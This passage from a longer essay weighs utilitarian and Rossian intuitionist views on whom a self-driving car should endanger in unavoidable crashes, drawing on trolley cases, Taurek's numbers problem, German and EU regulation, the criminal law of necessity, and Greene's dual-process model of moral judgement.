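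Some utilitarians accept that their view conflicts with ordinary moral opinion, and say that ordinary opinion is mistaken. Others denied that Ross had ordinary opinion on his side. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a contemporary critic, imagined a man who promises to replace a violin string for a friend, who then falls ill and can never play again. Almost everyone thinks the man no longer has to replace the string. Pickard-Cambridge said that a utilitarian can easily explain this, because the string would do no good, but that Ross seems committed to saying the man must still keep his promise. Ross replied that the man and his friend had both taken it for granted that the promise would lapse if this happened. That is a sensible reply, but a utilitarian can say that they took this for granted because keeping the promise would be pointless.

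David Phillips, a philosopher sympathetic to Ross, would drop non-maleficence from the list of duties. He finds it paradoxical that harming one person could be wrong when it would prevent two others from being harmed. He explains the special badness of harming by the attitude behind it, since wanting to hurt someone is vicious and failing to help need not involve that wish. This explanation gives the bystander very little protection from a car, because the software has no wishes and the engineers do not want the bystander to be hit. Critics have made a similar point about people, who may harm someone while wanting only the benefit that the harm produces. To protect the bystander, an intuitionist needs a duty about what is done to him, whatever anyone's attitude.

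Ross also wrote mostly about harm itself, while the car imposes a risk of harm. In 1930 he thought that a person who has promised to return a book does their duty only if the book arrives. On that view, a swerve breaches the duty not to harm only if it injures someone, which engineers cannot know beforehand. In his later Gifford Lectures, Ross found it paradoxical that someone who posts the book carelessly can do their duty while someone who posts it carefully fails, and he gave up his earlier view. For cars, non-maleficence makes more sense as a duty not to expose people to serious risks of injury, which engineers can try to follow before they know the result.

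### Known by reflection

Ross believed the principles on his list become self-evident to people with "sufficient mental maturity" who have given them enough attention. Children learn that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually they understand that two and two always make four. Ross thought people acquire moral knowledge in the same way, seeing that it is prima facie right to keep one particular promise, and then another, until they grasp the general principle. He did not think anyone could prove the principle, so he could only ask readers who disagreed to think about it again.

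Ross was much less confident about what to do when duties conflict. When people see that an act is prima facie right in one way and prima facie wrong in another, they know their verdict may be mistaken, so it is not self-evident. The verdict also does not follow logically from the principles, because no further principle says how much each one counts. He compared this to judging a poem, since nobody deduces how beautiful a whole poem is from its merits and defects.

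Robert Audi and Michael Huemer have defended intuitionism more recently, in different ways. In *The Good in the Right* (2004), Audi made Ross's view less dogmatic. He argued that a person can understand a self-evident proposition without believing it, at least for a while, so disagreement about a principle does not prove that it isn't self-evident. He also held that other evidence can support a self-evident principle. Audi connected and explained Ross's duties using Kant's idea that we must never treat people merely as means, although he thought people could know the duties without it.

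In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer argues that if something seems true to a person, the person has some justification for believing it unless there are grounds for doubt. People trust their eyes on this principle, but stop when they learn that they are seeing an optical illusion. He treats moral intuitions, which are how things seem before any argument, as evidence that can be overturned in the same way. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), he concluded that intuitionists should give up many common moral intuitions because of what is known about bias, and should generally trust abstract principles more than reactions to particular cases. So an intuitionist can accept that many people feel a swerve is wrong and still ask whether the feeling is reliable.

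Utilitarians rely on self-evident principles too. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick examined the duties of ordinary morality and found that most became vague or lost general agreement when he tried to state them precisely. He thought a few abstract axioms survived. One is that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone relevantly similar in similar circumstances. Another is that a person should care equally about all the times of their life. A third is that each person's good matters equally and a rational being should aim at good generally. Sidgwick based utilitarianism mainly on the third. Moore also thought that people could see without proof that the right act is always the one with the best consequences.

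The two schools therefore disagree about which principles are basic. A utilitarian engineer can't reject the duty not to injure the bystander just for resting on intuition, since Sidgwick's axioms do too. But a follower of Ross should be troubled that Sidgwick thought at least as carefully and reached a different list. Sidgwick himself said that people should be less confident in a belief when an equally competent judge disagrees. That applies to both schools, but it is particularly awkward for Ross, who claimed to be describing what thoughtful people already know.

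### Doing, allowing and double effect

Non-maleficence protects the bystander only if swerving counts as injuring him and braking does not count as injuring the five. The simplest argument for this uses the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The five are already in the car's path and braking reduces the danger to them, so a car that brakes seems merely to let them be hit. Swerving would harm the bystander, who is in no danger until the car turns towards him.

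But a car that doesn't turn also hits the five itself, like Foot's tram driver. Thomson noted in 1985 that a driver who fails to turn may just sit still. She admitted that it was hard to say why this counts as killing, but she was confident that it does. A car that brakes and still strikes the five has injured them, so the duty not to injure supports both options.

Which description is correct can change what the car should do. Suppose an intuitionist thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as allowing one. If braking merely allows the harm to the five, swerving counts as 0.40 and braking as 0.25, so the car should brake. If both manoeuvres cause harm, braking counts as 0.50, so the car should swerve. Ross would not have accepted one multiplier for every case, but anyone who thinks harming is worse than allowing harm has to decide which of the two braking does.

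Thomson described a surgeon who has carelessly given five patients a drug that destroyed their organs. If he does nothing, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them. An intuitionist might say that the car is like this surgeon, because the driving that endangered the five happened before they appeared. But the car seems more like the driver, because it is still moving and its software is still steering. The comparison with the surgeon is even weaker at design time, when every crash is in the future and the engineers can still choose whom the car will hit in each kind of emergency.

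The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, is another way to protect innocent people. On the usual version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. Pushing the man in Footbridge violates the third condition, at least if the collision with his body counts as the bad effect. Swerving does not violate it, because the car would save the five just as well if the pavement were empty. For swerving, only the last condition is in doubt, and it again depends on whether reducing expected deaths by 0.05 is enough.

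The doctrine gives questionable answers in other cases too. Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into another patient's room. The fumes would be a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. Thomson raised the opposite problem with a side track that loops back towards the five, so that turning the trolley saves them only because it hits a large man on the loop and stops. Saving them requires his body, as in Footbridge, but she thought the extra track could not make turning the trolley wrong. If both judgements are right, double effect wrongly allows making the gas and wrongly forbids turning the trolley.

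### Why Switch pulls the other way

Switch is difficult for intuitionists because most people approve of diverting the trolley even though it kills an innocent person. Ross thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are data for ethics, much as observations are data for science, so an intuitionist cannot ignore this approval. The distinction between doing and allowing makes turning the trolley look worse, because the bystander would kill one person by turning it but would only let five die by doing nothing.

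Part of the explanation is that the gain is much larger in the trolley case. Turning the trolley reduces five deaths to one, whereas swerving reduces 25 deaths to 20 in every hundred emergencies. If causing a death counts as twice as bad as allowing one, the bystander should still turn the trolley, because two is less than five. An intuitionist can therefore consistently approve of diverting the trolley and object to the car's swerve. But the size of the gain can't be the whole explanation, because it is just as large in Footbridge, and when a surgeon could take one healthy person's organs to save five patients, yet most people think the killing is wrong in both cases.

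In 1985, Thomson explained the difference by how the five are saved. In her view, it is permissible to redirect a threat from several people to fewer, provided that doing so does not itself violate anyone's rights, or at least any serious rights. Turning the trolley passes this test. The surgeon fails because he creates a new threat to a healthy person, and the hospital that makes the gas fails because it also creates a new threat. Pushing the man off the bridge redirects the trolley, but the push violates his rights even if he survives. Thomson admitted that she could not clearly explain why redirecting a threat should be an exception.

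On this account the swerve is probably permissible, because it makes the car that already threatens the five threaten one person instead. An intuitionist can object that driving onto an occupied pavement itself violates the bystander's rights, even if the car misses. This objection has to depend on where the bystander is standing and not only on the risk to him, because turning the trolley exposes the man on the other track to an even greater risk. Trolleys run on both tracks, but people on a pavement are entitled to expect cars to stay off it. Thomson considered someone who must trespass on the victim's land to reach the switch, and reluctantly accepted that such a minor violation would not make it wrong to turn the trolley. Violating the right to walk on a pavement without being driven at seems much more serious, since the purpose of that right is to keep people alive.

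Even in 1985, Thomson thought the man on the side track had something to complain about, because the bystander gives up the man's life without asking him. She thought turning the trolley might wrong him even though it was permissible, and that this helped explain why many people feel the bystander may turn it but doesn't have to.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson took that complaint further and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. She added a third option. The bystander can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill the one man, or turn it to the left and be killed himself. Thomson argued that morality does not require him to give up his own life, but that if he is unwilling to do so, he may not kill the other man instead. In a passage reproduced on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012), she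 compared killing him to stealing money to give to Oxfam because you don't feel like using your own. Turning the trolley to the right would be much worse than the theft, because it kills someone.

In the original case the bystander cannot sacrifice himself, but Thomson thought this made no difference to what he may do to the other man. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press explains that if it is wrong to sacrifice the man when there are three options, it should also be wrong when there are two. If so, the judgement that made Switch so puzzling was mistaken, and there is no trolley problem.

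Many philosophers were not convinced by Thomson's later conclusion that the bystander may not turn the trolley. In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver considers the argument that turning it is wrong because the one man has not consented and the bystander has a permissible alternative. Shaver replies that doing nothing lets five people die, which most people judge to be worse even though they knew all along that the man had not consented. The argument also works without the third option, so adding that option does not strengthen it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that Thomson was wrong to return to Foot's original solution. Kamm (2024) examines another argument for Thomson's later conclusion but tries to revive the trolley problem.

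If Thomson was right, Switch no longer gives intuitionists a reason to endanger one person for the sake of five. But this does not settle what the car should do, because her later argument was about a bystander, who would kill one person to avoid letting five die. The car is more like a driver who will kill someone either way, and on Foot's solution, which Thomson came to accept, that driver may choose to kill fewer people.

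Thomson's argument may matter more when there is a barrier, because the car then has three options much like those of her bystander: it can hit the five, the person on the pavement, or the barrier, which would endanger its own passenger. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, many people did not want to buy a car that would sacrifice them. By Thomson's reasoning, someone who insists that the car protect them cannot also ask it to save the five by hitting the person on the pavement. The comparison is imperfect because the passenger's own car threatens the five, so the passenger may owe them more than a stranger would. That difference makes it even harder to justify passing the danger to the person on the pavement.

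### No ranking of duties

H. W. B. Joseph, one of Ross's contemporaries, objected that our obligations are not just a collection of unrelated duties. John Rawls made a similar complaint in 1971. He called a theory that lists several principles without explaining how to weigh them "half a conception", because people who disagree soon have no arguments left to offer each other. Two engineers could both accept Ross's whole list and still disagree about whether to endanger the bystander.

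Ross replied that his opponents were no better off. Anyone who thinks knowledge and pleasure are both good must sometimes decide which matters more, and cannot prove the answer. Utilitarians who care only about wellbeing have the same problem when they set values for different injuries. Ross also saw no reason to expect every duty to have the same source. Keeping a promise and making amends for a wrong seem to matter for different reasons, and he accepted a list of duties because he thought fitting the facts mattered more than having a neat theory.

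The first reply only partly succeeds. Researchers can ask people how they would trade one injury against another, and a utilitarian can use their answers. But it is much less clear what evidence would show how much worse it is to injure a bystander than to let someone else be injured. The second reply is better. If morality contains several independent duties, a formula that ranks them in every case would be inaccurate, even if engineers found it convenient.

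Ross thought the duties not to harm others, to keep promises, to repair wrongs and to return services were generally more binding than the duty to do good. But he thought there were no general rules for comparing duties in particular cases, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". He meant a judgement made after reflecting as fully as possible on every aspect of the act, not a quick reaction, and he warned that even this judgement would be "highly fallible".

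Rawls ranked his own principles strictly, so that basic rights always came before a fairer distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that Ross could answer by asking whether a trivial violation of a right might be justified if it brought an enormous benefit to the worst off. A strict ranking of a car's duties would have the same weakness. Very few intuitionists would object if the car saved forty people by exposing someone on the pavement to a one in a million risk of death.

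### Judgement in advance

The other objection is that nobody can program such a theory. A motion planner needs instructions, and Ross offers only a list of duties and the advice to look carefully at each case. A person can follow that advice, but software cannot judge which duty is more pressing unless somebody has specified how.

Intuitionists can reply that designers can make the judgement beforehand. Designers can consider a car that must choose between five people in its lane and one on the pavement, decide what it should do, and repeat this for other numbers, risks and places. Engineers can then turn the decisions into weights, or into a hard constraint that rules out some manoeuvres. This does not require a master formula. It also fits one part of Ross's view, that people are more likely to do their duty if they reflect before acting.

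But the designers are judging types of case, and a type includes only the features that somebody thought to mention. Ross thought that whether an act is right depends on everything about it. Thomson gave an example of what a type could leave out. Suppose the five people on the track are Mafia members in workmen's clothes who have tied up the one man on the other track, hoping that someone will turn the trolley onto him. Anyone who follows the usual verdict on Switch will turn the trolley and kill him.

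Unforeseen cases on real roads are likely to be more mundane. Suppose a car's designers have told it never to swerve onto an occupied pavement, because people there are entitled to feel safe from traffic. Roadworks then close the pavement, and signs direct pedestrians into a coned-off strip of the road. Five pedestrians in that strip are in the car's path, and one construction worker is standing on the closed pavement. The reason for the rule now applies to the five as well, because they are walking where they were told to walk. If the software identifies pavements only by their kerbs, the car will protect the worker and hit the five, even though nobody has judged that to be right.

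The designers can add roadworks to their list afterwards, but that is too late to help the five. They can also write a default, such as braking in lane, for situations the software does not recognise, though the software may fail to detect that a situation is unusual. The software falls short of the careful judgement Ross had in mind. It falls less far short of an actual driver, who might have noticed the cones earlier and slowed down, but could not have weighed the duties in the last second either.

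## Where the two views part over harm to innocent people

Utilitarians and intuitionists often recommend the same manoeuvre. The 50 km/h case combines too many features to show why they sometimes disagree: the bystander is alone, faces a higher risk than each of the five, and is standing where cars should never go. Starting with a simpler case and changing one feature at a time is easier.

Suppose a car is braking hard on a road with two lanes in the same direction. One pedestrian is in its lane and another is in the next lane. Both are about 40 and crossing on a green signal, and whichever lane the car takes, the person there has a 20% risk of death. A utilitarian has no preference, because the expected harm is 0.20 deaths either way. An intuitionist may slightly prefer staying in lane if that counts as merely allowing harm, but this reason is weak because the car hits somebody in both cases.

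If the next lane contained a parked van instead of a person, both schools would have the car hit the van. A utilitarian compares a repair bill with a 20% risk of death. An intuitionist can add that money will make up for the owner's loss but not for the pedestrian's. Neither school would always put people's safety above property, since both would find it absurd to wreck a row of shops to spare someone a one in a million risk of a bruise.

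### Five people against one

Suppose five pedestrians are in the car's lane and one is in the next lane, and anyone in the lane the car takes has a 20% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 1.00 if the car stays in its lane and 0.20 if it changes lanes, so a utilitarian would change lanes. Most intuitionists would agree, because the car is in the position of Foot's tram driver and the gain is large enough to justify changing lanes on Ross's view. The two schools disagree when the gain is small, as it is when the car can spare the five only by swerving onto the pavement.

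Both schools assume that five deaths are worse than one. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a limited supply of a drug, all of which one man needs to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people an even chance.

In one version of Taurek's case, the drug belongs to David, and most people agree that he may take it himself and let the five die. Taurek inferred that a stranger with no special obligations to the five may also give it to David. He thought that if the deaths of the five were simply a worse outcome, David too would have to give up the drug. He denied that losses to different people add up, because each of the five, like David, would lose only one life.

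Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that David's permission applies only to David, because people may give their own survival extra weight, but a stranger has no such reason to favour him. Parfit also thought that the pains of different people can add up to something worse, even though nobody feels the total.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defended saving the larger group without adding up losses. With one person in each lane, a coin toss seems fair. Suppose a second person appears in the car's lane. If the software still tosses a coin, the newcomer's life has made no difference to the decision. Kamm and Scanlon argued that the newcomer's claim should break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer breaks the tie only together with the first person in that lane, so the argument may still depend on adding up losses.

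In the two-lane case, Taurek's coin toss has an expected harm of 0.60 deaths, three times that of changing lanes. Some philosophers prefer a lottery weighted by the size of each group, so that the car spares the five with a probability of five in six. This lowers the expected harm to 0.33 deaths and still gives the single pedestrian some chance of escape.

Taurek allowed an exception that matters for cars. He discussed a coast guard captain who can rescue either a large group or a small one from a volcanic island. The captain might have a duty to save the larger group if all the islanders had accepted that policy beforehand, when it improved each person's chances. Engineers also choose a policy beforehand, so even someone who agrees with Taurek about the drug could let the software count people, provided the policy improves everyone's chances.

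The tie-breaking argument is convincing when everyone faces the same risk, but it does not apply to the original pavement case, where the five each face a 5% risk and the bystander faces a 20% risk. Anyone who compares people one at a time and gives priority to whoever has most to lose will protect the bystander. A utilitarian has to add up the five smaller risks to justify the swerve.

### Crossing against the light

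If there is again one pedestrian in each lane, but the one in the next lane is crossing on a red signal, a utilitarian still has no preference. Both people face a 20% risk, and breaking a traffic rule does not make a person's life worth less. A policy of steering towards people who cross illegally might make a few pedestrians more careful, but as with motorcyclists and helmets, such choices would be too rare to change many habits.

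Suppose the software must expose one of two people to danger, and one crossed on red while the other obeyed the signal. An intuitionist may say that they are not equally innocent, because the person who crossed on red helped to create the danger, and that it is fairer to protect the other. The two views then conflict if the person who crossed on red faces a 25% risk and the other a 20% risk. A utilitarian would protect the person at higher risk, and this intuitionist would protect the one who obeyed the signal.

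Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, distinguishes desert from liability. A pedestrian who crosses on red deserves a fine at most. But when harm has to fall on someone, a person who is responsible for the threat may have a weaker complaint about bearing it, even though the harm is not a punishment.

It is hard for a car to judge whether a pedestrian is responsible for the danger, however. The signal may be broken, or the pedestrian may be chasing a toddler or too young to understand traffic lights. The car also contributes far more to the danger than anyone on foot. These are good reasons to give illegal crossing very little weight, perhaps only enough to decide between options when the risks are otherwise equal. A larger penalty would be justified only if the software were more confident about the pedestrian's conduct than it usually could be.

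### The passenger and the bystander

Suppose the car can either hit the pedestrian in its lane or swerve into a barrier, and either choice carries a 20% risk of death for the person endangered. A utilitarian is again indifferent. In practice, swerving will often have the lower expected harm because passengers are better protected, but this does not give passengers a lower moral status.

Many intuitionists would choose the barrier even at equal risk, because the passenger chose to ride and benefits from the journey. McMahan gives the example of a driver who keeps her car in good condition and always drives carefully, until a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian. He argues that the pedestrian may kill her in self-defence because, although she is not to blame, she knowingly chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing people, and the pedestrian did not.

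McMahan's critics think this asks too much of someone who was hardly responsible. A robotaxi passenger has an even better excuse than McMahan's driver, because the passenger neither steered the car nor wrote its software. Some passengers, such as small children, did not choose the journey either. Adult passengers know that roads are dangerous, but so do pedestrians. If knowing about a danger meant agreeing to it, no adult road user would be innocent and the distinction would be useless.

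Ross's duty of fidelity could favour the passenger if the manufacturer promised to keep its customers safe. But a promise to one person cannot remove a duty to another. Promising a friend a lift to the airport, for example, does not give the driver a right to hit pedestrians to get there on time. If the passenger and the pedestrian face equal risks, the intuitionist's case for steering into the barrier is fairly strong. It weakens as the passenger's risk rises above the pedestrian's, because the passenger's small share of responsibility has to justify a growing difference in risk.

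### A child and an old person

If an 8-year-old is in one lane and an 80-year-old is in the other, a utilitarian needs to decide whether to count deaths or years of life. If each would have a 20% risk of dying when hit, the expected number of deaths is the same in either lane. But the child might expect to live about 75 more years and the 80-year-old about 9, so the expected loss is 15 years of life from hitting the child and 1.8 from hitting the 80-year-old. Many utilitarians would therefore protect the child, and so would many people in surveys. These utilitarians can still count everyone equally, because they give a year of life the same value whoever lives it.

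Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can reverse the decision. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact. If an old person's risk of death is 40% and a child's is 20%, software that minimises expected deaths will steer towards the child (0.20 deaths against 0.40), while software that minimises expected years lost will steer towards the old person (3.6 years against 15).

A follower of Ross owes the child and the old person the same duty not to injure them, and it is hard to see how age could make one person's right to be left alone weaker than the other's. One reply is the "fair innings" argument, that the old person has already had most of what the child stands to lose. When there are too few organs for everyone, doctors also consider how long patients are likely to benefit. An intuitionist can answer that doctors are distributing help, whereas the car is distributing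 injuries. That answer is less convincing to someone who thinks the car will injure somebody whatever it does, so intuitionists may disagree about this case.

### A likely injury and many small risks

In the last variation, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. If the car brakes hard, the crowded bus behind it must brake hard too, and each of its 50 passengers has a 3% risk of a broken bone. If the car steers round the tree through a cycle lane, it will hit a cyclist, who has a 95% risk of a similar injury.

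Braking exposes 50 bus passengers to a 3% risk of injury each, so the expected number of injuries is 50 × 0.03 = 1.50. Steering into the cycle lane exposes one cyclist to a 95% risk, so the expected number is 0.95. A utilitarian would therefore choose the cycle lane. An intuitionist would normally brake, because steering into the cycle lane would foreseeably do serious harm to one person to spare others a danger that is small for each of them. The cyclist also has a far stronger complaint about a 95% risk than any single passenger has about a 3% risk.

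The utilitarian can reply that somebody on the bus will probably be hurt. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, and a broken arm hurts just as much when it was unlikely. In a hundred such emergencies, braking causes 150 injuries and hitting cyclists causes 95. People who judge policies by how each person ends up should find this troubling, even if they refuse to add up harms to different people, because everyone who is hurt has a similar complaint afterwards. The comparison favours the cyclist only if what matters is each person's risk before the crash.

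The two views also differ on whether a risk can wrong someone who escapes unhurt. For a utilitarian, a risk matters because of the harm it may lead to and the fear it causes. Suppose the car drives at the cyclist and just misses. If the cyclist never noticed, nothing bad happened to him, although the engineers may still have chosen a bad policy. Nelkin and Rickless would say that the car violated his right not to be put at risk. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that, even without injury or fear, a serious risk removes safe options from a person's life, much as a hidden trap on a path does even if the walker happens to step over it.

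A right against all risk would forbid driving altogether, because almost everything people do puts others at some small risk. Robert Nozick pointed out this difficulty in 1974. One solution is to limit the right to serious risks, but then somebody has to choose a threshold. Another comes from the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued in 1972 that people may impose risks on each other when the risks are roughly mutual. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a driver endangers a pedestrian more than the pedestrian endangers the driver. On Fletcher's approach, pedestrians therefore have a claim against drivers that drivers do not have against each other.

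| Change to the case | Utilitarian | Intuitionist | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people against one | Hit the one | Hit the one if the gain is large | Nobody loses five lives (Taurek) |
| One person crossed on red | No preference | Protect the person who obeyed the signal | The car cannot know why someone crossed |
| Passenger against pedestrian | No preference at equal risk | The passenger bears the danger | The passenger is barely responsible |
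| Child against old person | Protect the child, if years of life count | Usually no preference | The old person has already had a long life |
| Likely injury to one against small risks to 50 | Injure the one | Put the 50 at risk | More people get hurt over many emergencies |

### The German Ethics Commission

Lawmakers have had to answer some of these questions before philosophers agreed. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules, and those on unavoidable crashes combine parts of both views.

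Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. The members admitted that even this is too simple as a general rule, because damage to property can also injure people, as when a road tanker spills oil or a city's power grid collapses. They adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases. Hare gave much the same reason for simple principles.

Rule 8 is close to Ross's view. The members thought that a true dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. A human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but might not be culpable. Courts make such judgements afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the members did not think engineers could turn them into general instructions. The members wanted an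 independent public agency to study crashes and collect the lessons.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, yet it permits general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The ban on offsetting and this permission seem at first to contradict each other, because software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid several others, which looks like offsetting.

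The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving tried to reconcile the two views by arguing that a policy lowering every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest while nobody can yet identify the victims. It compared such a policy to compulsory vaccination, which protects the whole population although a few people suffer serious side effects. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make a very similar argument, and Nida-Rümelin had spoken to the commission's members about dilemmas.

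The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They followed a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The members acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers still argue about this judgment, but thought lawmakers should respect it.

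Deciding in advance does not by itself remove the tension, because the car does at run time exactly what the engineers decided at design time. The condition about everyone's risk does more to reduce it. In the two-lane case, any pedestrian might be in either lane, so a policy of steering towards the smaller group lowers the risk for nearly everyone. The pavement case fails the condition because people who mostly stay on pavements would be worse off. Taken literally, though, the condition requires an equal reduction for every road user, which hardly any safety measure achieves, since even airbags help some people more than others.

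The members also could not reach a consensus on emergencies in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can survive. They thought it reasonable to aim for the fewest deaths in such cases, but recommended further research.

Under the last part of rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This fits the intuitionist's verdict on the passenger and the bystander. But according to the commentary on the rules, the members also thought that nobody should have to give up their own life out of solidarity, so a passenger's safety does not automatically rank below that of innocent people outside the car. If the car must hit either a barrier or a pedestrian, it cannot satisfy both principles. Rule 9 suggests that the passenger should bear the danger, at least if the pedestrian counts as uninvolved.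 It does not help to choose between the five and the person on the pavement, because all six are on foot and none created the risk by driving.

### What the law requires in 2026

The German parliament turned only some of this into law. In 2021 it added section 1e, which covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved operating areas, to the Road Traffic Act. The official text as amended in May 2026, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must weigh their importance, ranking human life highest. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them further by personal characteristics.

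German law settles the case of the child and the old person in the intuitionist's favour, but it is much less clear about the other variations. Section 1e includes neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the special protection for uninvolved people in a crash. It does require a vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre from its remote human supervisor that would endanger road users or uninvolved people, but this protects both groups alike. A utilitarian could read the duty to reduce harm as permission to count victims, and an intuitionist could answer that the constitutional judgment of 2006 still limits what the Act may allow. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe the regulation of dilemmas in Germany as still ambiguous.

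EU rules are similar. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, an automated driving system may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, so a manufacturer cannot sell a car that favours its passenger over people outside. But the rule does not require the car to put outsiders first. When the risks are equal, it permits both the utilitarian's indifference between passenger and pedestrian and the intuitionist's preference for the pedestrian.

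The same regulation directs manufacturers to consider how vulnerable road users are, and gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable users, so a car may presumably account for a cyclist's lack of a protective shell. It is harder to say whether the car may also account for an old person's frailty, because frailty is a personal characteristic that changes the probability of death.

In March 2026, the EU changed these rules but left the ones on unavoidable danger unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, but only for cars with automated valet parking. Such cars may drive themselves in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. They must avoid all collisions with anyone in their path, and at those speeds regulators can require that the dilemma never arises.

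Great Britain has no statutory rule about whom a car should protect. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government announced plans in 2025 to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The safety standard is useful for judging a car's overall record, but careful and competent drivers could disagree about whether to swerve, as philosophers do.

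### Necessity and murder

Criminal law may still limit what engineers can choose. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the British philosopher John Harris attacked researchers who had asked the public whom self-driving cars should kill. He complained that they assumed it was permissible for a car to kill an innocent person when necessary to save others. Many legal systems, including English law, do not accept necessity as a defence to murder.

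The leading English case is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Two shipwrecked sailors killed a cabin boy who was close to death, and they and a third man survived by eating him. The court convicted the two of murder, but the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. A utilitarian might defend the killing because it probably saved three lives. The judges asked who could have the right to decide that the boy should die, and an intuitionist could ask the same about the engineers and the bystander.

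Paulo and colleagues reply that English law has become less absolute. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker twin but that both would die without it. One of the three judges relied mainly on necessity. But the judgment was narrow, and the weaker twin's dependence on her sister's heart and lungs was killing the sister, whereas a bystander on a pavement threatens nobody.

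Harris's point is also less decisive for cars than it first appears, because murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure. English juries may infer that intention if the defendant knew death or serious injury was virtually certain. The bystander has a 20% risk of death, and engineers working months earlier do not know he exists. They do know that a large fleet will eventually kill someone, but so does every car manufacturer, and nobody treats selling cars as murder. Prosecutors might find lesser charges, such as manslaughter by gross negligence, easier to prove. Some American law is more permissive. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, includes a "choice of evils" defence that can in principle cover a killing that saves more lives.

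German law distinguishes an act that is justified from one that is merely excused. In the classic example, from the ancient philosopher Carneades, two shipwrecked sailors need a plank that can carry only one. If the second sailor pushes the first off and lets him drown, German courts would treat this as unlawful but not punish it, because the law cannot expect a person to accept death. This excuse is little use to an engineer, who is in no danger and has plenty of time. Paulo and colleagues note that, on the conservative reading of German law, the excuse applies only when the person whose life is at stake makes the decision.

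They think lawmakers should treat the engineer's position as new, since they are regulating a recurring kind of crash rather than judging one desperate act. They argue that a law forbidding the car to choose between two people or groups may let both die to avoid blame for choosing, which they consider a serious loss in something as routine as traffic. The argument is strong if everyone will be hit unless the car steers away from some of them, which is the emergency on which the German commission could not agree. But in the pavement case, braking endangers the five and leaves the bystander safe, so a ban on swerving would leave the danger with the people who already face it and result in 0.05 more expected deaths.

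## What time pressure does to moral judgement

Philosophers and lawyers can spend years debating whether a car may swerve, but a human driver has about a second to decide. Psychologists have studied whether people answer moral questions differently when they have to hurry. Most of the experiments have participants read sacrificial dilemmas such as Switch and Footbridge on a screen, and even the strict time limits are usually several seconds long.

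### Greene's dual-process model

Joshua Greene developed the dual-process model to explain why most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man. According to Greene, deontological judgements come from automatic emotional responses, while utilitarian ones come from controlled cognitive processes. Controlled processes are slower and depend on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time.

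In Footbridge, the thought of pushing a man to his death produces a strong negative emotion. People may also work out that five deaths are worse than one, but they have to override the emotion to act on this, and most don't. The thought of pulling a lever produces a much weaker emotion, so in Switch people usually act on the calculation. Greene originally called cases like Footbridge "personal" dilemmas, because the agent seriously injures a particular person and the injury doesn't result from deflecting an existing threat. Switch is an "impersonal" dilemma.

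Greene and his colleagues first supported the model with brain scans. In 2001, they found that personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with working memory. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that this difference was between types of dilemma, so it did not show that people who approved of pushing the man used different brain areas from people who refused. In 2004, Greene's group did find more activity in a region linked to abstract reasoning when people approved of the sacrifice in personal dilemmas. But that region is active in many kinds of task, so activity there is weak evidence for any particular way of thinking.

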